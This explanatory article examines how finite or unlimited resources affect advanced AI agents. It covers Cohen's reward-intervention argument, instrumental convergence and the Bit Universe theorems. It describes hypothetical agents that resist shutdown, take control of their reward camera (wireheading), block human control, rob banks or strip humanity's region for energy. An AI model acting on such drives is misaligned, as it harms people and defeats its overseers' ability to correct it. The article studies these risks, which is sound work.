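# How resource availability shapes the long-run behaviour of advanced AI agents

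## What finite and unlimited resources mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions it predicts will achieve its goals. Current agents browse the web, write and run software, and carry out long projects with little supervision. Researchers who study the risks of far more capable agents want to know how they would behave over the long run. That seems to depend partly on how much energy, matter and computing power there is, and on whether humans and agents would have to compete for these resources.

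The best-known statement of this idea comes from Michael Cohen, a doctoral student in engineering at the University of Oxford in 2022. He had just published *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* in AI Magazine with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. The paper argues that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would probably bring about a catastrophe. Cohen then told the news site Motherboard, in an interview quoted in Tangermann's *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will “Likely” Annihilate Humankind*, that with infinite resources he would be "extremely uncertain about what would happen". With finite resources, he said, "there's unavoidable competition", and whoever competes with something "capable of outfoxing you at every turn" should not expect to win. Early press reports credited the work to Google DeepMind, where Hutter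 held a post, but the company denied any involvement, according to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*.

Cohen's remark combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that scarcity makes an advanced agent's long-run behaviour easier to predict, and the second is that scarcity brings the agent into conflict with humans. A forecaster might be quite sure what some agents would do even with unlimited resources. For instance, an agent that cares only about calculating digits of pi would presumably go on calculating them. Conversely, two parties might be certain to fight over a scarce supply without anyone being able to tell which would win. Cohen bases his forecast of who would lose on the agent's ability to outfox humans, not on scarcity. He said he could not tell whether an agent with infinite resources would be harmless.

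Cohen predicts how the contest would end, but not what the agent would do on a given day. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates this kind of prediction with chess. A person playing a vastly stronger program cannot guess its next move but can say with great confidence how the game will end.

A limited supply, however, leads to a contest only if someone wants more than there is. *Oh, Not This Again* (2022), a sceptical commentary in Mind Matters, quotes a longer version of the interview that includes this condition, saying the agent "would have an insatiable appetite for more energy". Much of the disagreement over Cohen's contrast is about that appetite, and stating it exactly requires a few terms.

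### Agents, goals and rewards

A robot that follows a fixed path is not an agent by the test in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), because its designers set its course beforehand and nothing in it generates actions in pursuit of a goal. Agency also comes in degrees. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, places a thermostat near the bottom of the scale, a chess engine that plans many moves ahead higher up, and a human being, who chooses and revises goals over decades, higher still. The thermostat belongs low on the scale because it has no model of what its signals cause. If someone swaps the heater for a cooling unit, the thermostat responds to a cold room by making it colder.

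A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives odd examples, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom remarks that few people have any drive to fill in a tax return, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about. Agents with very different final goals may share instrumental goals, such as surviving and gathering resources. Bostrom calls this thesis instrumental convergence.

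To reason about choices under uncertainty, economists and computer scientists give the agent a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number showing how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers over the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × u(outcome)

Suppose a pizza-delivery drone assigns a utility of 1 to a delivered pizza and 0 to an undelivered one. If a short route under power lines succeeds 90% of the time and a longer route succeeds 97% of the time, their expected utilities are 0.90 and 0.97, so the drone takes the longer route. A bigger battery helps this drone only if it raises one of those probabilities or lets the drone take a route that was out of range.

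One reason to suppose that an agent works this way is a classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, restated in Levine's survey. An agent behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function if it meets four conditions: it can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, tiny changes in probability do not reverse them, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which one it prefers. Real systems behave this way only roughly, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that they can still be called agents.

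Reinforcement learning means training or running an agent so that its actions earn as much of a numerical reward as possible. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* makes the usual comparison with a dog that works out which tricks lead to a treat. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and his co-authors trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson wondered how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients to cure as many as possible. The action is the choice of treatment and the reward is a cured patient. The problem is hard because the doctor does not know at the start how the action affects the reward and has to find out while treating people.

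Levine warns that a system trained on a reward often does not seek that reward once in use, especially when its surroundings differ from those in training. Cohen's contrast concerns agents that do plan to maximise reward over a long period, so it applies to other agents only to the extent that their goals create a similar demand.

### Resources and rivalry

A resource, in the broad sense used here, is anything an agent can possess that expands what it can do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares build this idea into a mathematical model. The agent allots resources to different regions of the world, and the actions it can take in a region depend on the resources allotted there. Since the agent can always leave a resource unused, having more never removes an option. Resources in this model include energy and matter, and also technology, which turns some resources into others.

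The most immediate resource for software agents is computing power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares it to food, without which a human can do nothing. But the paper notes that extra computing power lets an agent run larger swarms, take more reasoning steps and keep more in memory, while extra food gives a human no comparable benefit.

Some resources are rival, meaning that one party's use makes them unavailable to another. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) lists charging slots, relay bandwidth and priority in traffic as everyday resources for which AI-run devices already compete. A car in the last charging slot keeps every other car out. The car's route-planning algorithm is not rival, because a second car can run a copy without taking anything from the first. However, running the copy uses electricity and processor time, which are rival.

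A resource can be rival without being scarce, as when three cars share ten charging slots. Here, a finite setting is one in which the parties' total demand can exceed the supply they can reach. Scarcity therefore depends on demand as well as supply, and a single party with unlimited demand makes any bounded supply scarce. The "insatiable appetite" in Cohen's remark is a demand of this kind. He and his co-authors wrote in The Conversation that humans would compete with the agent "for every joule of usable energy on Earth". If the agent can always use another joule, doubling the Earth's energy would double what the parties compete for without creating a surplus.

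In an unlimited setting, by contrast, one party's use of a resource does not reduce what others can have. Agents can still conflict, however, if their goals are incompatible. In a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen considers two agents, one trying to set a reward to 1 and the other trying to set it to 0. Their situation is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. It remains zero-sum however much extra energy both have, because they disagree about the state of one particular thing.

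In *The loss of control of AI*, the abstract of a March 2026 talk, Cohen (2026) mainly attributes the danger to incentives. Agents trained to maximise long-term reward have an incentive to secure complete control over it, which means blocking human control. This explanation does not mention energy, and an agent with all the energy it could ever use might still have reason to shut people out of the process that sets its reward. Scarcity therefore explains only part of the 2022 conflict claim. It explains why people who never go near the agent's machinery would suffer too, since they need energy to grow food and the agent has another use for it.

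### Four meanings of "unlimited"

People often mean different things by "unlimited resources". A supply can be unlimited in total, at each moment, or relative to what anyone currently wants, or it can be unlimited because reaching it takes no effort or resources. The table names these four meanings and applies them to computing time.

| Meaning | What it requires | Computing time as an example |
|---|---|---|
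| Endless stock | The total over all future time has no upper bound | A data centre that runs forever supplies endless processor-hours, but only a fixed number this afternoon |
| Endless flow | Any amount is there for the taking at any moment | No real computer comes close; a shortage could arise only in whatever it takes to reach the supply |
| Surplus | Supply far exceeds present demand | Half the processors stand idle today, until an agent that copies itself fills them |
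| Free access | Reaching the supply costs nothing | A free public server admits everyone and slows down when too many arrive |

A resource can be endless in total but limited at any given time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that sunlight supplies roughly 10 million joules per square metre of land per day, or a little under 120 watts averaged over day and night. Even if the Sun never burned out, two agents that each needed 10 million joules today from the same square metre could not both have them. The endless supply helps only if one of them can wait. An agent that is indifferent between getting its energy this year or in a thousand years can let others go first, but energy that arrives tomorrow does not help an agent fend off a risk today.

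A surplus can end if demand keeps growing. A sensor that draws 10 watts uses 864,000 joules a day, less than a tenth of the solar energy that falls on the square metre, so sunlight there is plentiful. If the owner doubles the number of sensors every year, the eight sensors after the third doubling still need less energy than the sunlight delivers. The sixteen after the fourth need nearly 14 million joules a day, more than even a perfect panel could catch.

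Sunlight is freely available, but capturing it requires an initial outlay of energy and material on equipment such as solar panels. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch", meaning an action that needs some resources to start but causes no permanent loss of resources and yields new ones. A "free lunch" would need no resources to start. The difference matters for an agent that begins with few resources. If it lacks what it needs to start, it can't use even a huge supply, and it may have to compete for those initial resources.

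Bostrom describes a future in which that entry cost nearly vanishes. A civilisation able to build spacecraft that repair and copy themselves could gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe by building and launching a single successful one. By human standards, this would create an enormous surplus of resources with almost free access. Their flow would still be limited because nothing travels faster than light, and their stock would be limited because the accelerating expansion of the universe puts more distant regions permanently out of reach.

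Of the four meanings, only endless flow guarantees an unlimited setting, and only if it holds for every resource, including those needed to obtain the others. If energy were endless but the panels to collect it required a rare metal, agents would compete for the metal instead. Cohen did not say which meaning he intended by "infinite resources", but endless flow makes his contrast with finite resources sharpest. Under that reading, nearly every setting anyone could expect to meet is finite, from a lifeboat to a galaxy full of unclaimed stars. The interesting disagreements, about whether very large supplies make conflict unlikely, all concern finite settings.

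### Unlimited time and unlimited intelligence

Discussions of unlimited resources tend to bring in unlimited time as well. Bostrom lists time among the basic resources, alongside space and matter, and an hour on a particular processor is a rival resource. But an agent's time horizon, the span over which it plans, is different, because two agents can both care about the next million years without either using those years up. The horizon is part of the agent's goal and affects how much the agent demands, but it doesn't change the supply.

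A long horizon can make a given supply of resources too small, so an agent with "forever" ahead of it does not thereby have unlimited resources. On Hear This Idea, Cohen describes an agent that would go to extraordinary lengths to cut the risk of losing its reward at some point in the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, because small risks are worth removing over such a period. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would have no such reason, even with the same planet and energy available, and Cohen accepts that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave in the way he fears. In his 2026 talk, he names short-sightedness among the possible remedies, though it would make the system less capable.

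An agent's intelligence is also limited. Textbook theory assumes an agent that always finds the action with the highest expected utility, and Levine calls the hidden assumption of unbounded computing power a serious drawback. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 plans, and a machine that checked a billion of them per second would need more than three thousand years, so real agents rely on shortcuts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also concede that their own model, in which the agent is more or less omniscient, shows what a perfect maximiser would do but little about what a limited one would manage to discover.

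Planning ability and resources are distinct, since an agent could plan perfectly with only one small battery or plan badly with endless energy. They are harder to separate in machines than in people, because an agent can use computing power, which is a resource, to think better, and better thinking can make a given supply go further through more efficient technology. But both effects have limits. Levine's pizza drone, whose map labels a highway as the delivery address, will set the pizza down in traffic however long it computes, unless it also makes an observation that corrects the map. Better thinking also can't get more energy out of a battery than it holds.

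### The unlimited setting as a thought experiment

The unlimited-resource setting is a thought experiment for finding out which predictions about an agent depend on scarcity. It removes scarcity while keeping the agent's final goal, intelligence and time horizon the same.

If energy were unlimited, the agent that calculates digits of pi would still be expected to resist being switched off, because it can't calculate anything while it is off. It would no longer be expected to cover farmland with solar panels, because it could have all the energy it wants without the farmland. It would still gather resources, drawing more and more energy into its calculations, but this would no longer deprive anyone.

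Assuming unlimited resources creates a technical problem, which lends some support to Cohen's "extremely uncertain". If an agent values every additional paperclip equally and any quantity of material is available at once, then for each plan there is another that yields more paperclips, and no plan is best. The rule "choose the action with the highest expected utility" then selects no action, so it can't be used to predict what the agent will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares avoid this problem by assuming that everything in their model is finite. If the reward has a ceiling, such as a score that cannot rise above 1, a best plan may well exist even with unlimited resources. Some of the unpredictability in the unlimited setting therefore comes from the mathematics of unbounded goals and is not evidence of how agents behave when they have plenty.

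With that caution, the thought experiment separates two reasons for worry that discussions of AI risk often treat as one. Bostrom gives both in one footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." An agent with unlimited resources would not need humans as raw material, or the land and energy they live on. It could still regard them as a threat if they could switch it off or change its goals.

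## Why agents with different goals gather resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share tendencies such as protecting themselves, acquiring resources and using those resources efficiently. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

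Omohundro argued that computing or moving anything takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources," he wrote, as quoted in *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. An agent that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal will therefore try to get more of them. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that such a system has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in the process.

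He later applied the argument to a chess robot in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). The robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. It could get the computing power by breaking into computers and the money by robbing banks. Since its utility function gives no weight to theft, the robot would refrain from stealing only if theft were a poor way to get what it needs.

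Only some resource-gathering behaviour depends on scarcity. Omohundro argues that a robot has reason to gather resources early because it can use them for longer and stop others from using them. If energy were unlimited, the robot would still want it sooner, but it would gain nothing by reaching a power station before anyone else. It would also have no use for the methods, from trade to murder, that Omohundro lists for acquiring other agents' resources.

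The drive towards efficiency depends even more directly on scarcity. Omohundro expects an agent to divide its resources among its parts until an extra unit would add the same expected utility in any of them. If a game-playing robot would win more games by spending another joule on its search algorithm than on its arm, it should move energy from the arm to the algorithm. With unlimited energy, it could give each part all it can use and would not need to make this trade-off.

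### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom generalised the argument. He calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would raise the agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such goals. His examples include acquiring resources, surviving, keeping one's final goals unchanged, reasoning better and developing better technology.

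The definition covers only what would help an agent, and the inference goes from there to what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that this follows, since an agent may have other values that hold it back. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, makes a similar distinction. It finds strong evidence that a generic AI design could end up with the drives, which is a weaker claim than that it very likely would.

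Arbital also points out that gathering resources may beat doing nothing and still not be the best plan. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but nobody should expect travellers to buy it if another seller charges $400. So gathering resources is convergent only if, for most goals, no plan without it does better. To define "most goals" more precisely, Arbital considers utility functions that fit in a computer program of 20 to 1,000 bits, discards those that are too hard to compute, and requires at least 90% of the rest to favour the strategy. The threshold is arbitrary, and any judgement about whether gathering resources meets it rests on intuition, because nobody has done the count.

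Some agents would want every joule they could reach. Arbital gives a sufficient condition, in which π stands for a plan and E[U | π] for its expected utility:

For every plan π, there is a plan π′ that uses one more joule, with E[U | π′] > E[U | π].

An agent that makes as many paperclips or diamonds as possible meets this condition. So does a benevolent agent building a civilisation of flourishing people, if it could always use more energy to make that civilisation slightly larger.

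Bostrom argues that a superintelligent agent could have reason to keep gathering resources even without rivals. People often gather more than they need for social reasons, such as gaining status, friends or mates. A lone superintelligent agent would have no such reasons, but Bostrom calls the suggestion that it would therefore stop much sooner "entirely unwarranted". With mature technology, the agent could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including faster thinking, new minds, backup systems and defences. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant resources to protect it better and to build computers that work out better uses for it. Each addition might help less than the one before, but once self-copying spacecraft exist, each also takes less effort, so Bostrom thinks the expansion could continue indefinitely.

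Impatience would not stop an agent from gathering resources either. Suppose the agent discounts future resources by a fixed percentage each year. The benefits of a spacecraft launched 100 million years from now would be worth almost nothing to it today, but the resources used to launch it would be discounted by roughly the same factor. If the launch is worthwhile when the time comes, it is therefore worthwhile in the agent's present plans.

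Bostrom allows that, without an efficient means of space travel, an agent may use up more resources in expanding than it gains. A late starter may also have nowhere to expand if others of similar power have already secured everything within reach. He also concedes that nobody fully understands the strategic problems facing an agent that is unsure whether it has powerful rivals. His argument is therefore strongest for a single agent with no serious opposition. Cohen's forecast concerns a similar case, since he assumes an agent that can consistently outwit humans.

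### Regions, actions and resources

Omohundro and Bostrom both rely on the idea that more resources give an agent more ways to reach its goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out when extra options can't make things worse. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent now, and Π₂ the set open to it with more resources. If every plan in Π₁ is also in Π₂, with the same value and at no extra cost, then:

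best value in Π₂ ≥ best value in Π₁

In practice, acquiring resources takes time and may provoke a response, and these drawbacks can outweigh the benefit. Even without these drawbacks, an agent with more resources can achieve at least as much utility as before, but not necessarily more. An agent that simply maximises utility is therefore bound to acquire resources only if they would increase the utility it can achieve.

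Benson-Tilsen and Soares built their model to find out when an agent would take resources from a part of the world it does not care about. They divide the universe into regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its current state and that action.

The actions available to the agent in region i depend on Rᵢ, the resources it allots to that region. The agent then gets back a set of resources, Tᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ), which may contain more or less than it put in. Resources it does not allot carry over to the next step. Every region has at least one action that needs no resources, so the agent can always leave a region alone.

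Utility depends on the final state of the universe and is a sum over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

A plan specifies all the agent's actions and allotments from start to finish. The agent adopts a plan with the highest utility among those its resources allow. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not specify which plan it adopts if several tie.

The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value in every state of that region. Because the regions' utilities add up, what happens in region i doesn't affect how much the agent values the other regions. An indifferent agent therefore acts in region i only for the resources.

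An action is "null" if it yields nothing beyond what the agent put in, so that Tᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ. An action preserves resources if the agent gets back at least everything it put in, so that Tᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊇ Rᵢ. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region that all preserve resources, at least one of which is not null. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. This definition is stricter than the paper's example of solar panels suggests. Panels return the energy used to build them only later, so under a literal reading, building one is a cheap lunch only if a single time step is long enough to include both the energy use and the return.

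### When the agent may take and when it must

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about this agent.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i. Let b be a best plan, and let c be a cheap lunch in region i that needs only resources that b leaves unused. Then at least one best plan takes resources from region i.

If b already takes something from region i, there is nothing to prove. If it doesn't, the agent can add c to it. The agent gets back everything it puts into region i, so it can carry out the rest of b as before. It also does not care how region i ends up, so U(b with c) = U(b). Since b was a best plan, b with c is one too. The agent can add a free lunch like c to any plan, whatever it values in the other regions.

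But the original plan, which took no resources, is still just as good. Suppose a driver with enough fuel for a journey passes a pump that gives petrol away. If stopping takes no time, the driver will arrive whether or not they fill up. Theorem 1 establishes only that filling up is among the best plans. If the tank would run dry before the destination, every successful plan includes a stop. Theorem 2 covers this kind of case.

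**Theorem 2.** Suppose again that the agent is indifferent to region i. Let u be the highest utility it can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Let b now be a plan for the other regions and c a cheap lunch in region i, such that:

1. c needs only resources that b leaves free;
2. c supplies the resources that b needs;
3. U(b) > u.

Then every best plan takes resources from region i.

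To see why, let k be the constant utility the agent assigns to region i. If it carries out c and uses the proceeds for b, its total is U(b) + k. If it takes nothing from region i, its total is at most u + k, which is less than U(b) + k because of the third condition. So every best plan takes something from region i.

**Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent does care about region i, and let Δuᵢ be the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's utility. If the first two conditions hold and U(b) > u + Δuᵢ, the agent still takes resources from region i under every best plan.

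Here the agent may damage something it values by taking resources, but it loses at most Δuᵢ and gains more than that elsewhere.

In these theorems, "takes resources" means that the agent performs at least one non-null action in the region. Whether it takes everything in the region depends on how much it can use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a stronger claim in their discussion, that an agent with no preferences about a region will strip it whenever doing so yields net resources. Theorem 2 also requires that the extra resources raise the agent's utility. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which both authors were affiliated, announced the work in *New paper*. The announcement has a similar condition, that the resources must be useful enough to outweigh what extracting them uses up.

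### The Bit Universe

To illustrate the theorems, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region. Burning a 0 or a 1 yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. The agent can also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of ones in each region, weighted by that region's wᵢ and summed over all regions.

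Suppose there are two regions, a and h, with four bits each. Region a starts as 0000 and has a weight of 1. Region h, where humans live, starts as 0101 and has a weight of 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. The agent starts with no energy and has plenty of time. The table shows the best result the agent can achieve for each number of bits it burns in h.

| Bits burned in h | Bits burned in a | Energy gained | Ones in a at the end |
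|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the agent leaves h alone, it has to burn two of the zeros in a to flip the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns all of h, it can flip every zero in a, for a utility of 4. Burning h needs no energy, so it is a free lunch, and it supplies exactly the energy the agent needs. With u = 2 and U(b) = 4, all three conditions of Theorem 2 hold. The theorem guarantees that the agent will burn at least one bit of h, and the table shows that its only optimal plan is to burn all four bits.

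Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that if the agent is indifferent to h and the other regions together contain at least as many zeros as h has bits, every best plan burns all the bits in h or all but one. Leaving one unburned can be optimal only when the zeros outside h outnumber the bits in h by an odd number. For example, if there were five zeros outside h instead of four, all with a weight of 1, the agent could burn three bits in h and one of those zeros, then flip the other four. This would give it four ones, the same as burning all of h.

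### The same universe with free energy

Now suppose the agent can draw unlimited energy from outside both regions, with everything else unchanged. It can flip all four zeros in a without touching h, so u is now 4. Burning h as well can't improve on that, because a has only four bits. The third condition of Theorem 2 therefore fails, because it would require a utility above 4.

Theorem 1 still applies. Burning h remains a free lunch, so some best plans burn it, but others leave it alone. All of these plans have a utility of 4, so the model no longer determines what happens to h. This is an inference from the theorems, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not discuss this case.

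With free energy, the plans tied for best include ones that flip bits in h for no reason as well as ones that burn them, so each of the four bits could end up as 0, 1 or X. That makes 3⁴ = 81 possible final states for h, only one of which is the state in which the humans started. The model has no rule for choosing among the best plans, so it doesn't imply that h has a 1 in 81 chance of surviving intact. In a real system, the choice could depend on something as trivial as the order in which the software lists its options.

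This is one exact way to read Cohen's remark that infinite resources would leave him "extremely uncertain". An observer who knew the agent's goal, its abilities and the rules of its world could predict exactly what would happen to h if energy were scarce, but not if it were free. Region a ends up as 1111 either way, so free energy makes the agent harder to predict only in the places it does not care about.

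The tie requires only enough outside energy to cover everything the agent can use, not an infinite supply. Four units would be enough here, because a has only four bits to flip. If a contained a million zeros, four units would fall far short and the agent would burn h as before.

Ties between plans are also easily broken. If burning or flipping a bit in h reduced the agent's utility by even a millionth of a unit, every best plan would leave h alone. If burning a bit there raised utility by the same amount, every best plan would burn all of h. Frank Tipler claims that powerful agents will leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore reply that plentiful energy elsewhere is not enough unless an agent would lose more than it gained by stripping the Earth.

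### An agent that cares a little

In the Bit Universe, an agent that gives the region h a little weight does not spare it, because the small weight breaks the tie against the humans. The table shows what the best plans do to h, which starts as 0101, at three weights.

| Weight of h | No energy at the start | Free outside energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burn all four bits (utility 4) | Any of 81 final states (utility 4) |
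| 0.1 | Burn all four bits (utility 4) | Turn h into 1111 (utility 4.4) |
| 0.6 | Burn the two zeros, keep the two ones (utility 4.2) | Turn h into 1111 (utility 6.4) |

If energy is free and the weight is 0.1, leaving h unchanged gives a utility of 4 + 0.2 = 4.2. Turning its two zeros into ones raises the utility to 4.4, so every best plan makes this change. If the people in h depend on the pattern 0101, they will predictably lose it, even without any shortage, so that the agent can gain 0.2 units of utility.

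None of the three theorems covers this case. They concern taking resources, and flipping a bit yields none, so it is a null action. The agent reshapes h simply because it prefers ones. It would leave h alone if the region already consisted of ones, or if its utility function placed enough value on the pattern the humans need.

When energy is scarce, Theorem 3 applies at the lower weight. The state of h can change the agent's utility by at most 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and 4 is greater than 2 + 0.4, so the agent must take something from h. At a weight of 0.6, the state of h can change utility by up to 2.4, and 4 is less than 2 + 2.4, so the theorem no longer guarantees this. The agent still burns the two zeros in h, along with one bit in a, and uses the energy to flip the other three bits in a. It leaves the two ones in h intact, for a total utility of 3 + 1.2 = 4.2. The condition in Theorem 3 is therefore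 sufficient but not necessary for the agent to take resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that if the agent gives h any positive weight, a best plan leaves at most one zero there. If it left two, the agent could burn one and use the energy to flip the other. They take this as a model of the human predicament. Human preferences are complicated and the agent was not optimising for them, so a region it pushes to an extreme is unlikely to satisfy them. This conclusion depends heavily on the toy utility function, in which more ones are always better. An agent that valued h for what its inhabitants wanted would treat it quite differently.

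### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that no real system can plan as perfectly as their agent, but they argue that a sufficiently powerful approximation would very likely strip the same regions if it could work out how. The model doesn't show how capable a system must be before it behaves this way. A limited agent in the Bit Universe might never discover that the bits in h can burn. But limited agents may also gather resources for reasons that don't apply to a perfect planner. For instance, more computing power would help them plan.

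The paper also acknowledges that the physical world lacks the sharp boundaries between regions that the model assumes. In the model, what the agent does in region a can affect region h only through the resources it moves between them. On a real planet, an agent that used enormous amounts of free energy in one place would heat its surroundings. The tie between burning h and leaving it alone assumes no such side effects. With them, h could suffer even if the agent never took anything from it.

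The agent also stands outside the world it acts on. Nothing in a region can damage it or switch it off unless the modeller adds a special rule, such as one that removes all the agent's useful actions when certain regions enter certain states. The authors call such additions "somewhat ad hoc". Without such a rule, the people in h cannot switch the agent off, so it has no reason to act against them as a threat. The free-energy case therefore tests only whether the agent would want h as raw material.

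*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) starts from a general definition of power and finds some support for the idea that agents gather resources, but acknowledges that treating resources as useful for any goal requires considerable idealisation. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that many such theorems, including those of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, assume agents with little moral understanding or motivation.

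Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out rivals, which is its most important omission for Cohen's contrast. It can include other agents only as parts of a region whose responses the main agent can already predict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the main agent would trade with others only as long as trade brought it more than force would. But in the Bit Universe, the inhabitants of region h never bargain, hide their bits or fight back. Energy there is scarce enough for the agent to take what humans need, but nobody contests it, so the Bit Universe offers no evidence about who would win such a contest.

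## The argument that a reward-maximising agent would want all available energy

Cohen's forecast, unlike the Bit Universe, involves a contest between humans and an agent that plans to maximise its reward over a very long time. Such an agent seems at first easier to satisfy than one that makes paperclips, because its reward might be a score that can't rise above 1.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a reward-maximising agent would have an incentive to take control of the process that delivers its reward. They add in The Conversation that it would then want all available energy to keep that control. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) had earlier studied how agents might bypass their intended objectives by taking shortcuts to reward, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

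### The box and the camera

Cohen begins by assuming away a problem that worries many researchers, how to measure what people want. In this thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always correct about how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, as they could for chess, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect its reward.

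On Hear This Idea, Cohen describes two hypotheses the agent could form. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal hypothesis, which is closer to the agent's own computation, is that reward equals the number the camera records. As long as nothing has come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit every past reward.

To find out which hypothesis is right, the agent has to make the number on the box differ from the number in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4, and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. The agent receives 1, because the software reads whatever number is in front of the camera, and this refutes the distal hypothesis. The agent's best plan is then to keep a 1 in front of the camera, whatever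 happens to the world that the box measures.

No experiment could refute the proximal hypothesis in the same way, because all the agent's information about reward comes through the camera. Cohen and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never distinguish the message from what it is about.

One of the podcast's hosts asked whether the designers could hold up the paper during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count, perhaps by pressing a button. Cohen replied that a slightly longer proximal hypothesis would still fit the training data, namely that reward equals the number the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He thought that enough such complications might make the agent dismiss the proximal hypothesis from the start, and he wanted researchers to look into it.

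Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat it as a special case of reward hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but captures the designers' intentions poorly, whereas in wireheading the agent interferes with the measurement itself. A better measure would help with the first problem, but it would not help in Cohen's example because the magic box already measures perfectly.

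### Six assumptions

Cohen sets out the argument's six assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The table lists them in paraphrase, each with a case in which it might fail.

| Assumption | What it concerns | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown surroundings at least as well as humans do | The agent | A narrow task that needs no theory of where reward comes from |
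| 2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on the result | The agent | An agent that expects the worst from any untried plan |
| 3. It has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis | The agent, given its training and surroundings | An agent that has only ever seen chessboards |
| 4. Testing the two hypotheses costs little | The world, and the agent's time horizon | An agent that cares only about its next five rewards |
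| 5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | The world | An agent sealed in a room with its operator |
| 6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | The agent compared with its opponents | Opponents that play as well as the agent |

The chess example shows why Assumption 3 depends on the agent's surroundings. "Reward comes from winning at chess" is a much simpler theory than the proximal hypothesis, "I am on Earth, and reward comes from a computer that is simulating a chess game", so a chess program could ignore the proximal hypothesis without doing worse. But an agent that does useful work in the wider economy has to understand computers and cameras anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

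Assumption 4 depends on how far ahead the agent looks and how likely it thinks each hypothesis is. Suppose it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about its next five rewards, each worth at most 1. A test would gain it at most about five billionths of a reward, so it shouldn't bother. If it gives both hypotheses reasonable odds and expects to collect rewards for a million years, even a test that sacrifices many rewards is worthwhile.

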